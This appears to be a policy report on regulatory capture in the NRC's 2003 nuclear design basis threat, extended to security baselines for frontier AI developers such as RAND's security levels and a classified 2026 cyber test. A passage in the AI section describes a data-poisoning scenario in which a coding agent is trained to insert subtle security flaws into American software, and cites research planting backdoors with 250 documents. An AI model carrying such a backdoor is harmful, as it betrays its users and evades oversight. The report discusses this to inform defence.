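Disclosing who proposed a change carries some risk. The audit described one of the removed weapons as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. Brian took this to mean rocket-propelled grenades, and a terrorist could have made the same guess. Publishing criteria could also give away information. If the NRC announced that it excluded every weapon that guards could not lawfully counter, an attacker could work out which weapons the plants had not prepared for. More general criteria would reveal less but would also constrain the commissioners less.

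The NRC did not make this argument when it commented to GAO on criteria. It was concerned that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, but that concern applies equally to secret criteria, so secrecy does not explain why the commissioners had none. Publishing the memorandum on the 2003 decision would not have provided any criteria either, because the memorandum gave no reason for removing the two weapons.

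The label "sensitive" is also a poor guide to how much harm disclosure would do. In 2009, the government accidentally published a 267-page draft declaration, labeled "sensitive but unclassified", about civilian nuclear sites. *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage*, an article by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that GAO found no harm to national security and no need for extra protection at the sites. An NRC official still objected to leaving the document online, saying it might put American uranium companies at a commercial disadvantage. The federation had republished the document and so had an interest in the outcome. The comparison with a DBT is also limited, because officials had already checked that the declaration contained nothing of direct importance to national security.

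In the 2007 rule, the NRC described the threat in general terms, invited public comment, and left the specific weapons in secret guidance. People were able to argue about air attacks, the 1967 regulation and the private-force standard without knowing how many attackers the plants had to resist. This suggests that much of the policy debate could have taken place in public in 2003. But only a reviewer with access to the guidance could find out whether the two weapons were back on the list and check how the NRC applied the rule's general principles.

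### Review after three years

GAO was such a reviewer, but it started too late to affect the 2003 decision. It began its audit in November 2004, just after the plants' deadline for putting the new defences in place, and published its findings in the spring of 2006, three years after the vote. By then a change would have been expensive. NEI had warned in 2003 that one of the proposed weapons would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and the plants had since installed more of it. If, in the summer of 2003, an outside reviewer had questioned the removal of the two weapons, the commissioners could have reconsidered before licensees submitted their security plans the following April.

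Secrecy explains only part of this delay. GAO had already examined the NRC's oversight of plant security in a September 2003 report, and its recommendations included more frequent and realistic mock attacks. But it did not review how the commissioners had chosen the DBT until Shays asked it to. Congress could have had people with the right clearances review that choice earlier, without making any part of the DBT public.

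## Was it capture?

GAO's auditors left open whether the industry had captured the NRC. Danielle Brian of POGO called the NRC a "captured regulator" in her written testimony, but the public evidence does not prove that. The industry probably influenced parts of the DBT, but nobody has shown that this harmed the public, or that the NRC would have decided otherwise without NEI's comments. Concern about cost is also a serious rival explanation. The Department of Energy, which has no licensees, set its own DBT below an intelligence estimate in the same year because of cost.

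### A test for capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He was describing rules that companies want, such as limits on new competitors. Nuclear companies did not want a tougher DBT, so capture here would mean weakening a rule, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

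Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars often diagnosed capture too easily, for example by pointing out that an industry liked the result. They defined it as the repeated or consistent steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. To demonstrate it, a critic has to establish three things:

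- Benchmark: a defensible account of what the public interest required, which others can challenge.
- Departure: a policy that moved away from the benchmark and toward what the industry wanted.
- Cause: deliberate action by the industry that plausibly brought about the move.

The definition does not require corrupt officials. Honest regulators can be captured if the industry's efforts keep leading them to worse decisions.

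Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the regulation still helps but less than it should. The dispute over the 2003 DBT is about weak capture, since strong capture is implausible for a rule that made plants prepare for a more dangerous attacker than before and cost the companies a great deal.

A reasonable benchmark is that plants should prepare for any attack terrorists could plausibly mount, unless the guards cannot lawfully resist it, a named public agency has agreed to stop it, or the defence would cost far more than the harm it is likely to prevent. The NRC is not allowed to use the cost exception when it defines adequate protection, but a fair account of the public interest should include it, because customers may pay for wasteful security. Someone who rejects that exception will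 find more departures from the benchmark than the table below lists.

| Part of the DBT | Did it depart from the benchmark? | Did the industry cause the departure? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Disputed. The figure matched most known terrorist cells but not the September 11 attacks | No sign. GAO reported no objection from NEI |
| Vehicle bomb | Unknown, because the sizes are secret | Probably. The staff adopted NEI's figure after reading its comments |
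| Weapons the staff dropped | Probably, for some. The Energy Department included some of them in its DBT for sabotage | Possibly. NEI had objected to them, but terrorists had also rarely used them |
| Two weapons the commissioners removed | Probably. The staff had made a strong case for both | Possibly. NEI had objected to at least one, and a commissioner gave the same legal reason as NEI |
| Carrying weight | Unknown. The staff's figure rested on professional judgment | No sign |
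| Insider | Partly. Screening cannot stop an insider who passes it | Possibly. NEI had made a similar argument, but the NRC had long believed in screening |

No part of the DBT clearly meets the whole test. The two weapons come closest, because one commissioner thought defending against one of them was affordable and no public agency is known to have taken responsibility for either. Even there, the link to NEI is circumstantial. The commissioners had NEI's cost estimates, but at least one of the three in the majority wanted more study before deciding what guards could handle.

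The number of attackers shows why the test for capture requires evidence that industry caused a departure, as well as evidence of the departure itself. Brian called the NRC's assumption of a single small cell perhaps the most important evidence that the agency was in denial. She cited security analysts who expected a serious attack to involve at least a squad, which is 12 people in the Army's Special Forces and 14 in the Navy SEALs. She may have been right about the threat, but this is her weakest evidence of capture, because NEI is not known to have asked for a smaller number and the NRC could have underestimated the threat without industry influence.

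A single revision of one rule would also not show the repetition that Carpenter and Moss required. The failed 2009 proposal and the 2026 decision to let companies run their own mock attacks could be part of a pattern. But the reasons for the 2009 votes are not public, and in 2026 the commissioners were also responding to a presidential order to reduce burdens on the industry.

### The arguments at the 2006 hearing

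Brian told the House Committee on Government Reform that the industry got "two bites of the apple", first with the threat assessment staff and then with the commissioners. She argued that the resulting DBT reflected what the companies were willing to pay for. She wanted security professionals to determine the threat first, and the government to step in and charge the industry if private guards could not meet it.

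In her written testimony, she also explained why leaving a threat to the police was risky. The Energy Department assumed in its planning that a SWAT team would need an hour and a half to two hours to assemble, reach a site and engage the attackers, but she expected an attack to succeed or fail within three to eight minutes. Energy Department officials had told GAO that they too expected any attack on their sites to end before outside help arrived. This is a strong argument against excluding a weapon because another agency is expected to deal with it, unless that agency can stop the attackers before they reach the plant.

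Some of her other claims went further than the audit:

- She wrongly blamed the commissioners for the smaller truck bomb, but only in her written testimony.
- She said the commissioners had removed weapons because the industry claimed the defence was too expensive. GAO found that they gave different reasons, and cost was only one of the considerations.
- She wrote that the NRC had "caved in" over .50-calibre rifles. GAO's public report does not identify the weapon that would have made the plants' shielding obsolete.
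- She said the Energy Department protected its sites against the weapons that the NRC had rejected. GAO confirmed this for some of the weapons the staff had dropped, but did not say whether it was true of the two that the commissioners removed.

Brian was more generous at the end of her oral statement, when she expressed great respect for many of the NRC's security staff, and for McGaffigan in particular, and said they were making honest efforts under "tremendous pressure". This charge is more plausible than her remarks about caving in, and it is still compatible with weak capture.

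Diaz, the NRC's chairman, answered that the commissioners' deliberations had been "totally separate from the industry". He said each commissioner had spent months following the intelligence and consulting other agencies, and that he himself had gone to the Defense Department to question its experts. The commissioners clearly did not depend on NEI for their view of terrorism. But "totally separate" is too strong, since their papers included NEI's cost estimates and the staff had already revised the recommendations after meeting with the industry.

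Merrifield pointed out that the NRC had issued very costly orders and said it would act "irrespective of whether the industry likes it or not". The interim measures it ordered in February 2002 are good evidence for this. The NRC issued these orders without industry input, and according to Diaz they amounted to a supplement to the DBT and added protection against attack from the water. A thoroughly captured agency would probably not have issued them. However, the orders also weaken the NRC's claim that it consulted the industry during the threat assessment to save time. A year earlier, it had acted faster without consulting anyone outside government, although it then had to clarify the orders.

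In his opening statement, Marvin Fertel, NEI's chief nuclear officer, argued that plants were far more secure than before September 11 and that the industry accepted that some threats exceeded the DBT. He did not defend NEI's objections to the draft. Nuclear companies had been the first to join two Department of Homeland Security programmes that looked at threats beyond the DBT. By then, 22 sites had completed a risk assessment and 20 had completed a comprehensive review with federal, state and local agencies. Christopher Crane of Exelon added that the law leaves many threats to the police and the military.

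The Homeland Security reviews are relevant because they could show who would respond to an attack beyond the DBT. But they mostly covered security outside the plant's fence, and they did not oblige companies to buy defences that the NRC had decided not to require. The comparison with 2001 doesn't settle the main question either, since security can improve greatly and still be weaker than the threat justifies. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, made a similar argument in 2026, defending the latest cuts by calling plants "among the most hardened" industrial facilities in the country, according to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*.

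### The Energy Department's DBT for sabotage

Brian's best comparison was with the Energy Department, which sets a DBT for its own sites where attackers might try to release radioactive material. The department used intelligence similar to the NRC's, and contractors supplied its guards. The Government Accountability Office found that the NRC's requirements were generally less rigorous than the department's, especially on the equipment attackers might use. NRC staff had told their commissioners that the two agencies had long been committed to comparable protection for comparable facilities.

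The gap between the agencies' DBTs has several weaknesses as a measure of the industry's influence. It would be a fair measure if lobbying were the only difference between the agencies.

The auditors compared the NRC's April 2003 DBT with two later documents, an Energy Department DBT from October 2004 and a list of attackers' weapons from February 2004. The department therefore had up to eighteen months longer to study the threat. GAO had also publicly criticized the department's previous DBT, which was issued only a month after the NRC's.

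GAO later compared sites with weapons-grade material and found that the Energy Department's guards also had legal authority to carry fully automatic weapons and use deadly force that guards at NRC-licensed sites lacked. Brian was right that private employees can do more than the NRC asked of them, but what they can do depends partly on the law. The legal limits on guards support the NRC's view that some threats were too much for its licensees, though they don't affect defences such as a screen or a thicker wall.

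Finally, GAO compared the requirements, not the security that guards and barriers provided. The Energy Department gave its sites two more years to comply, so for a time a nuclear plant may have been better prepared for its weaker DBT than a department site was for its stronger one.

Department officials told the auditors that the size of vehicle bomb a site can withstand depends on the site, which is close to NEI's argument about land. The department also left the defeat of air attacks to other federal agencies, but told its sites to consider how to limit the damage. The department has no licensees, yet it reached much the same position on aircraft as the NRC, so industry lobbying is probably not needed to explain why the NRC excluded air attacks. Wells confirmed at the hearing that the NRC's staff had never recommended including an air attack.

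The department's DBT for sites with nuclear weapons, or material for making them, was stricter still, but the number of attackers it assumed is a poor guide to the right number for a power plant. Department officials said that the theft or detonation of a weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage, and this greater harm justifies stricter protection. Brian had a good answer to the NRC's separate point that thieves would also have to escape: the biggest danger at a weapons site is a suicidal attacker who assembles and detonates a nuclear device on the spot, and who has no more need to get out than a saboteur at a reactor.

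### The same material under two regulators

GAO found a closer match in two companies with NRC licences that hold weapons-grade uranium, as some Energy Department sites do. POGO's *GAO Report* identifies them as Nuclear Fuel Services in Tennessee and a division of BWXT in Virginia, which make fuel for the Navy. In 2000 the NRC tightened their security to make it comparable to the department's. But GAO's September 2007 report to Shays found that the agencies' DBTs for such material had since diverged. The auditors thought the same kind of material should have the same protection wherever it was, and recommended a common DBT.

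They gave three reasons for the difference. First, the department had relied on the Postulated Threat, an assessment of likely attacks on nuclear weapons facilities led by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which the NRC had helped prepare but believed did not apply to commercial sites. Second, the NRC had kept its DBT within what it thought a private guard force could resist. Third, the two agencies had not fully shared classified information since September 11 about how terrorists might misuse the material.

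Lobbying is not on that list. POGO nevertheless presented the report as proof that the NRC had given in to the industry, and quoted a passage about basing the DBT on what the industry considered feasible. That passage referred to GAO's 2006 finding about power plants, which was only that the NRC appeared to have done this. GAO did note that the NRC used a similar process for both kinds of site, so the concern may carry over, but the 2007 report did not establish that it does. POGO also said the two companies had to prepare for about half as many attackers as the department's sites, but the public report gives no numbers.

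The NRC's new chairman, Dale Klein, rejected the common DBT in a letter (NRC, 2007). He argued that the form, quantity and attractiveness of the material varied between sites, and that the Postulated Threat was a Defense Department product that did not represent the wider intelligence community. The Postulated Threat included a warning against using it as the sole basis for changing security. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency also opposed a common DBT, which makes it harder to dismiss the NRC's position as a favour to its licensees.

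Klein's argument about materials could justify different protection at two particular sites, but it is a weak reason for a general difference between government and commercial sites, because enriched uranium is just as useful to a bomb-maker whether the government or a private company owns the building. The comparison suggests that the private-force standard lowered the NRC's DBT even where the stakes were as high as at a weapons site, but it cannot show whether the industry's influence lay behind that standard.

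### How cost shaped the Energy Department's threat

The department is an awkward model for the watchdogs to cite because it had trouble keeping cost out of its own DBT. In an April 2004 report to the House Committee on Government Reform, GAO examined the DBT that the department had issued in May 2003 for sites with nuclear weapons or weapons material. In most cases, that DBT assumed a smaller threat than the intelligence estimate, known as the Postulated Threat. The number of attackers approached the lower end of the estimate only at sites handling complete weapons. At the other sites, the number was about the same as in the department's DBT of the early 1980s.

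Officials at all levels told the auditors that concern about resources had played a large role in setting the DBT. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford. The department's own study of earlier DBTs had found that political and budgetary pressure seemed to have affected their number of attackers too. Arguments about resources had even delayed the Postulated Threat, which was supposed to be an intelligence assessment.

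The department's Office of Security gave three other reasons for departing from the estimate:

- It believed the estimate covered only sites with complete weapons. The auditors found that the document made no such distinction.
- It regarded the higher figures as a worldwide worst case over ten years, while its DBT looked five years ahead and terrorists would find it harder to operate in the United States. The 1998 estimate had distinguished between threats at home and abroad, but the 2003 estimate, written after September 11, did not.
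- It treated the estimate as a guide that policymakers need not follow rigidly. The document supported this, although the department's previous DBT had copied the estimated number of attackers exactly.

These reasons resemble the NRC's. Both agencies discounted attacks abroad because attackers would find it harder to operate in the United States, and both reserved the right to depart from an intelligence assessment. Some officials in the Energy and Defense Departments objected to adjusting the number of attackers according to the target. They thought the DBT should describe the threat, and that decisions about how much to protect each site should be made separately. GAO made much the same point about the NRC two years later.

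Meeting a stricter DBT also proved difficult. POGO reported that fewer than half of eleven weapons sites would be ready for the department's later DBT by its 2008 deadline. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008) reports that the department's nuclear security agency had given the Livermore laboratory in California a waiver from current requirements. The laboratory held about a ton of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and some seven million people lived within fifty miles. An agency can thus keep a demanding DBT as its official standard but exempt individual sites when it cannot afford to comply.

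The department's experience shows that a DBT can be set below the threat estimated by intelligence without an industry campaign. It does not quite show what would happen with no private influence. Brian told Congress that no industry lobbied the department, but the contractors that ran its sites had commented on drafts of the 2003 DBT, and the Office of Security often adopted comments from the field. The contractors probably had less reason than NRC licensees to object to the cost of security, since the department paid for it.

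The watchdogs could make a better reply. The Energy Department had to fund its DBT from its own budget, so it had an obvious reason to keep the threat affordable. The NRC did not pay for the plants' guards, so someone had to make the companies' costs matter to it, and NEI worked hard to do so. This reply is not conclusive, because the NRC routinely studied the costs of its rules and had asked for NEI's estimates. Still, budget pressure at the Energy Department does not by itself explain what the NRC did.

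### Four explanations

The remaining explanations are that the commissioners made a sound judgment about feasibility, that the NRC moved too fast, and that competent people disagreed about thin evidence. The table compares them with capture.

| Fact | Capture | Feasibility | Haste | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff adopted NEI's size for the vehicle bomb | Fits well | Fits partly, since only some sites lacked land | Fits, since NEI offered a ready figure | Possible |
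| The staff kept the violent insider and one weapon that NEI opposed | Fits poorly | Fits poorly for the insider | Neutral | Fits well |
| The commissioners removed two weapons for different reasons | Possible | Fits well | Fits partly, since one wanted more study | Fits partly |
| The commissioners cut the carrying weight | Neutral | Fits poorly | Fits, since they wanted more study | Fits well |
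| The Energy Department later included some of the dropped weapons | Fits | Fits partly, since its guards had wider powers | Fits, since it took longer | Fits |
| The NRC still refused to adopt criteria in 2007 | Fits | Fits partly | Fits poorly | Neutral |

Haste explains why the same staff analysed the threat and dealt with the industry. It explains the content of the DBT less well, since the Energy Department spent 21 months on its 2003 DBT and still fell short of the intelligence estimate. Honest disagreement explains the carrying weight well, and explains reasonably well why the staff dropped some of the weapons. Feasibility best explains the removal of the two remaining weapons, if it includes affordability, as it did for at least one commissioner. Most likely, these factors combined, and NEI's comments tipped some close decisions. That would be industry influence, and it would also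 be weak capture if those decisions left the public with too little protection.

The matching bomb size is the most suggestive fact, but its weight depends on how likely the staff were to choose that size without NEI, which outsiders don't know. Suppose the staff were considering five sizes and, without NEI, would have been equally likely to choose any of them. They would then have matched NEI's figure one time in five by chance, and every time if they had adopted it. Someone who began by giving even odds that they had adopted it should raise that probability to 83 percent after seeing the match. But NEI may have proposed the size that past attacks best supported. If the staff would have chosen that size four times in five anyway, the probability rises only to 56 percent. Proof that they had copied the figure would still not show that it was too small.

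Several records could distinguish between the explanations. The staff's screening results from before and after they met with the industry would show whether the staff had changed their view of the terrorists or only their recommendation. Comments from the twelve states and the federal agencies would also help, because NEI's influence would look less important if an agency with no interest in the plants' costs had also called the larger bomb unrealistic.

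NEI's reported objections covered only two of the five categories that Wells listed at the hearing. If he was right that the staff lowered four of the five, they lowered at least two that NEI is not known to have opposed. That would suggest that the staff trimmed the draft generally, unless NEI raised further objections that GAO could not publish. Checking Wells's count would require the drafts.

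The most useful record on the two weapons would be the study the commissioners ordered of defences against one of them. If it found that guards could not reasonably resist the weapon, the feasibility explanation would be much stronger. If it found a practical defence at a modest price and the commissioners still left the weapon out, feasibility would no longer explain the omission. Neither would haste, because the staff resumed their regular threat reviews in October 2003 and the commissioners then had chances to reconsider. The case for capture would be considerably stronger.

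## Who is setting security baselines for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, still largely choose for themselves which attackers to prepare for. In 2026 the U.S. government drew up a secret framework with comments from three of them, but its classified test measures a model's capabilities and doesn't set what attacks the developer must be able to resist. Outside experts have proposed several kinds of security baseline, including some that developers would only have to comply with and others that they would write themselves.

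### Why governments worry about theft and sabotage

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it, and the developer cannot get them back. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, has warned, without giving examples, that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI developers' "models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

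In April testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) said the Chinese Communist Party seemed to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. The party also buys data from brokers and intercepts data in transit. A developer that prepared only for hackers could still lose its secrets through a supplier or an employee.

An attacker may also want to alter a model instead of copying it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make a model less capable from attacks that make it serve the attacker. In its main scenario, set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The coding agent trained on this material adds subtle security flaws whenever it recognises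 American software, and nobody notices for nine months.

The scenario is invented, but parts of it have some experimental support. Banerjee and Aarne cite work in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The result does not show that 250 documents would be enough for the largest models, which are much bigger, but it suggests that an attacker might not need to control much of the training data.

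Insiders could help with either kind of attack, since some employees need access to the weights or the training data to do their jobs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a government screening process for these employees. The screening might require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites the NRC's rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

Nevo also gives two reasons why companies will probably spend too little on security if governments do not intervene. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in a war, for example, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. And a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that do not. Both reasons seem sound, although companies have a strong interest in keeping their model weights from competitors.

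### RAND's security levels

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which proposed five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker it is meant to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
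| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

This resembles a DBT because it starts with a description of the attacker and derives the defences from it. But RAND published its levels, and it cannot require developers to meet them. Its list of 38 ways to attack an AI developer is also much broader than the ground assault at the centre of the NRC's DBT. It includes guessing passwords, exploiting unpatched software, bribery, placing a spy among job applicants, armed break-ins and military takeover.

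According to Nevo, the leading companies' public commitments in 2025 fell well short of the top level. Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The companies may have strengthened their plans since then, but in December 2026 VandeHei (2026) still described the labs as securing and policing themselves in an Axios article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

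No company can buy level 5 protection today because, according to Nevo, no existing facility or security plan can defend a frontier model against a determined operation by a highly capable state while also letting the developer make full use of the model. Nevo therefore proposes a two-to-three-year national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, staff screening and buildings. Small pilot sites would run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale data centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

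Nevo calls the aim "optionality", meaning that the country would have the tools ready without having to use them all at once. This makes the proposal easier for developers to accept, because it would not by itself slow them down. It also postpones the hardest decision, about which developers must use the tools. The tools would protect nothing until someone made that decision, and Nevo leaves open whether the government should require their use, pay for it or leave it to the companies.

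### The classified test for AI models

The closest public parallel to the secret DBT is a test for AI models that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

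In the same period, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

This framework classifies models by their cyber capabilities and does not define the attacker that a developer must resist, so it is closer to a hazard rating than to a DBT. A company with a model far above the threshold could protect its weights poorly, and the order would not require it to improve. The order does make it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its section on frontier models mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions for the government's access to a model. The framework itself may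 go further, but the White House has not published it.

Developers had several chances to influence the result:

- May 2026: A draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days' access. According to the lobbying firm BGR, in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials wanted 14.
- June 2: Trump rejected the draft and signed an order that allowed up to 30 days.
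- June and July: The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.
- August 3: A White House official stated that the framework was complete, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported.
- August 4: Officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms.

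Only one request that the White House accepted is publicly known. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which relays a Politico report, the request was to let developers continue A/B testing during development without government interference. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. It is unclear from the published accounts how large these tests can be. The exception could defeat much of the purpose of early access if it lets a company try an unreleased model on millions of people, but the government gave up very little if the exception covers only small trials.

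The evidence of influence is weaker here than for the DBT, where auditors could compare the drafts. Journalists have had to rely mostly on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the process can see the companies' other edits or how many the White House refused. The order also required officials to design the framework with the companies, so their involvement was expected. The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft, but the draft was already finished by then.

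### Who the framework leaves out

Three people familiar with the framework told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026) that it exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

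Exempting open models makes less sense for a test of hacking ability than for a standard on theft. A theft standard would have some reason to exempt them, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. But an open model that could break into a hospital's network would be at least as dangerous as a closed one, and harder to withdraw. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best closed ones, so the exemption may have mattered little in August, though it will matter more if open models catch up.

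Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish its AI framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, worry that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Objections to secrecy in the AI case are partly about competition between companies, whereas in the nuclear case the people shut out were mainly watchdog groups.

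Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration on August 3. According to Campus Technology, they asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would make the decision, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The request seems reasonable, since all four questions are about procedure and the answers would not help anyone build a better hacking tool.

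The administration has released very little since. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

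The test also lacks an outside check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and work for the agencies involved, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. That would protect them more from industry influence than from government influence, since the Defense Department is one of their main customers. The order gives no role to Congress or its auditors.

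### How voluntary the framework is

Developers may have less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an account of the August meeting in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University. She called the arrangement a soft compliance system and thought a company could not really refuse once the White House had decided that its model was a security risk.

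Events in June support her view. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, and officials approved each partner. The government was clearly not just carrying out the developers' wishes. But it may not be as firm about how developers guard their models as it was about releasing them. Stronger security could cost the companies a great deal, and customers would rarely notice it.

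### The NSA and the labs in December 2026

The NSA's dealings with the labs became public in early December. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

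VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei still describes the cooperation as smart and proactive.

The NSA disputes part of this account. On December 7, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the agency was considering limits on such research. The next day, in the statement quoted by Lotz, the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology" and described its work with the labs as a joint defence against foreign spies. The two accounts conflict less if the NSA asked for a pause in one line of research but doesn't think that slows technology in general. But the NSA did not mention the request in its denial, so the statement does not settle the matter.

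Officials worried that China might steal the labs' research and reportedly asked the labs to stop the work. Public accounts do not mention a minimum level of protection that would have let it continue. A pause may have been the quickest safe choice, especially if nobody could promise that the labs would withstand a serious attempt at theft. It is not a lasting substitute for security, because the labs still hold their existing results and the weights of the models that produced them.

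The collaboration the NSA describes could include confidential advice on which attackers to expect, but the agency has not said whether the labs must follow any of it. Congress can also order security standards in its annual defence and intelligence authorization acts, and agencies can write them into contracts. A classified baseline could therefore exist even though the June order does not specify an attacker that developers must defend against. If there is one, a developer might know of it from a contract while its competitors and the public do not.

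### Proposals for a security baseline

Another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), offers the most systematic set of options. It examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and then outlines four approaches for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows more directly from nuclear regulation. It proposes sorting AI models into published hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and setting required safeguards for each level.

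The table compares these with the proposals by Nevo and by Banerjee and Aarne.

| Proposal | Who would define the threat or the standard | Developers' role | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitch and colleagues: government-enforced standards | A new Commerce Department institute, under a law passed by Congress | Assess their own risks, submit a security plan and comply | Auditors, inspectors and government hackers |
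| Mitch and colleagues: authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office and the agency that runs federal purchasing | Join if they want to sell to the government | Outside assessors |
| Mitch and colleagues: industry certification | An industry-led consortium | Help write the standard and choose whether to join | Outside auditors and a consortium committee |
| Mitch and colleagues: self-regulation with government help | Each developer, with intelligence from the government | Choose their own practices | No common check |
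| Nevo | Intelligence agencies would report on threats, and the White House would coordinate | Work with the government on tools and secure sites | The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA |
| Banerjee and Aarne | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary guidance | Adopt the guidance if they wish and share intelligence | Teams from the intelligence agencies and private security firms |
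| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies | Meet the published safeguards | Independent examiners working inside the companies |

Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to provide the most security, because these would cover every high-risk developer and could aim to stop nation-states. They also expect this approach to burden the industry most. They rate self-regulation last for security and expect it to impose no burden. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. It would give developers the strongest reason to lobby against the approach most likely to stop a foreign intelligence service.

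Industry certification would draw on developers' knowledge of which controls are practical, and developers might take a standard more seriously if they had helped to write it. But the consortium would need them to join, and Mitch and colleagues expect it to keep the requirements lenient for that reason. Authorisation for federal use has a milder form of the same problem, since a company that finds the rules too strict can give up government business. Neither would be a good way to decide whether developers should be able to resist the most capable states, because developers could opt out if they disliked the requirements.

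Mitch and colleagues also recommend consulting the affected companies, partly to avoid needless burdens and partly because companies are more likely to comply with rules they consider legitimate. This is good advice for deciding how to protect a data centre but weaker advice for judging how capable a foreign spy agency is, a distinction the NRC blurred in 2003.

A new Commerce Department institute would also need protection from political pressure. The department already has a centre for AI safety and standards. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, an arrangement that had raised concerns about the centre's independence. An institute in that position could resist the industry and still soften a standard because the White House wanted faster AI development.

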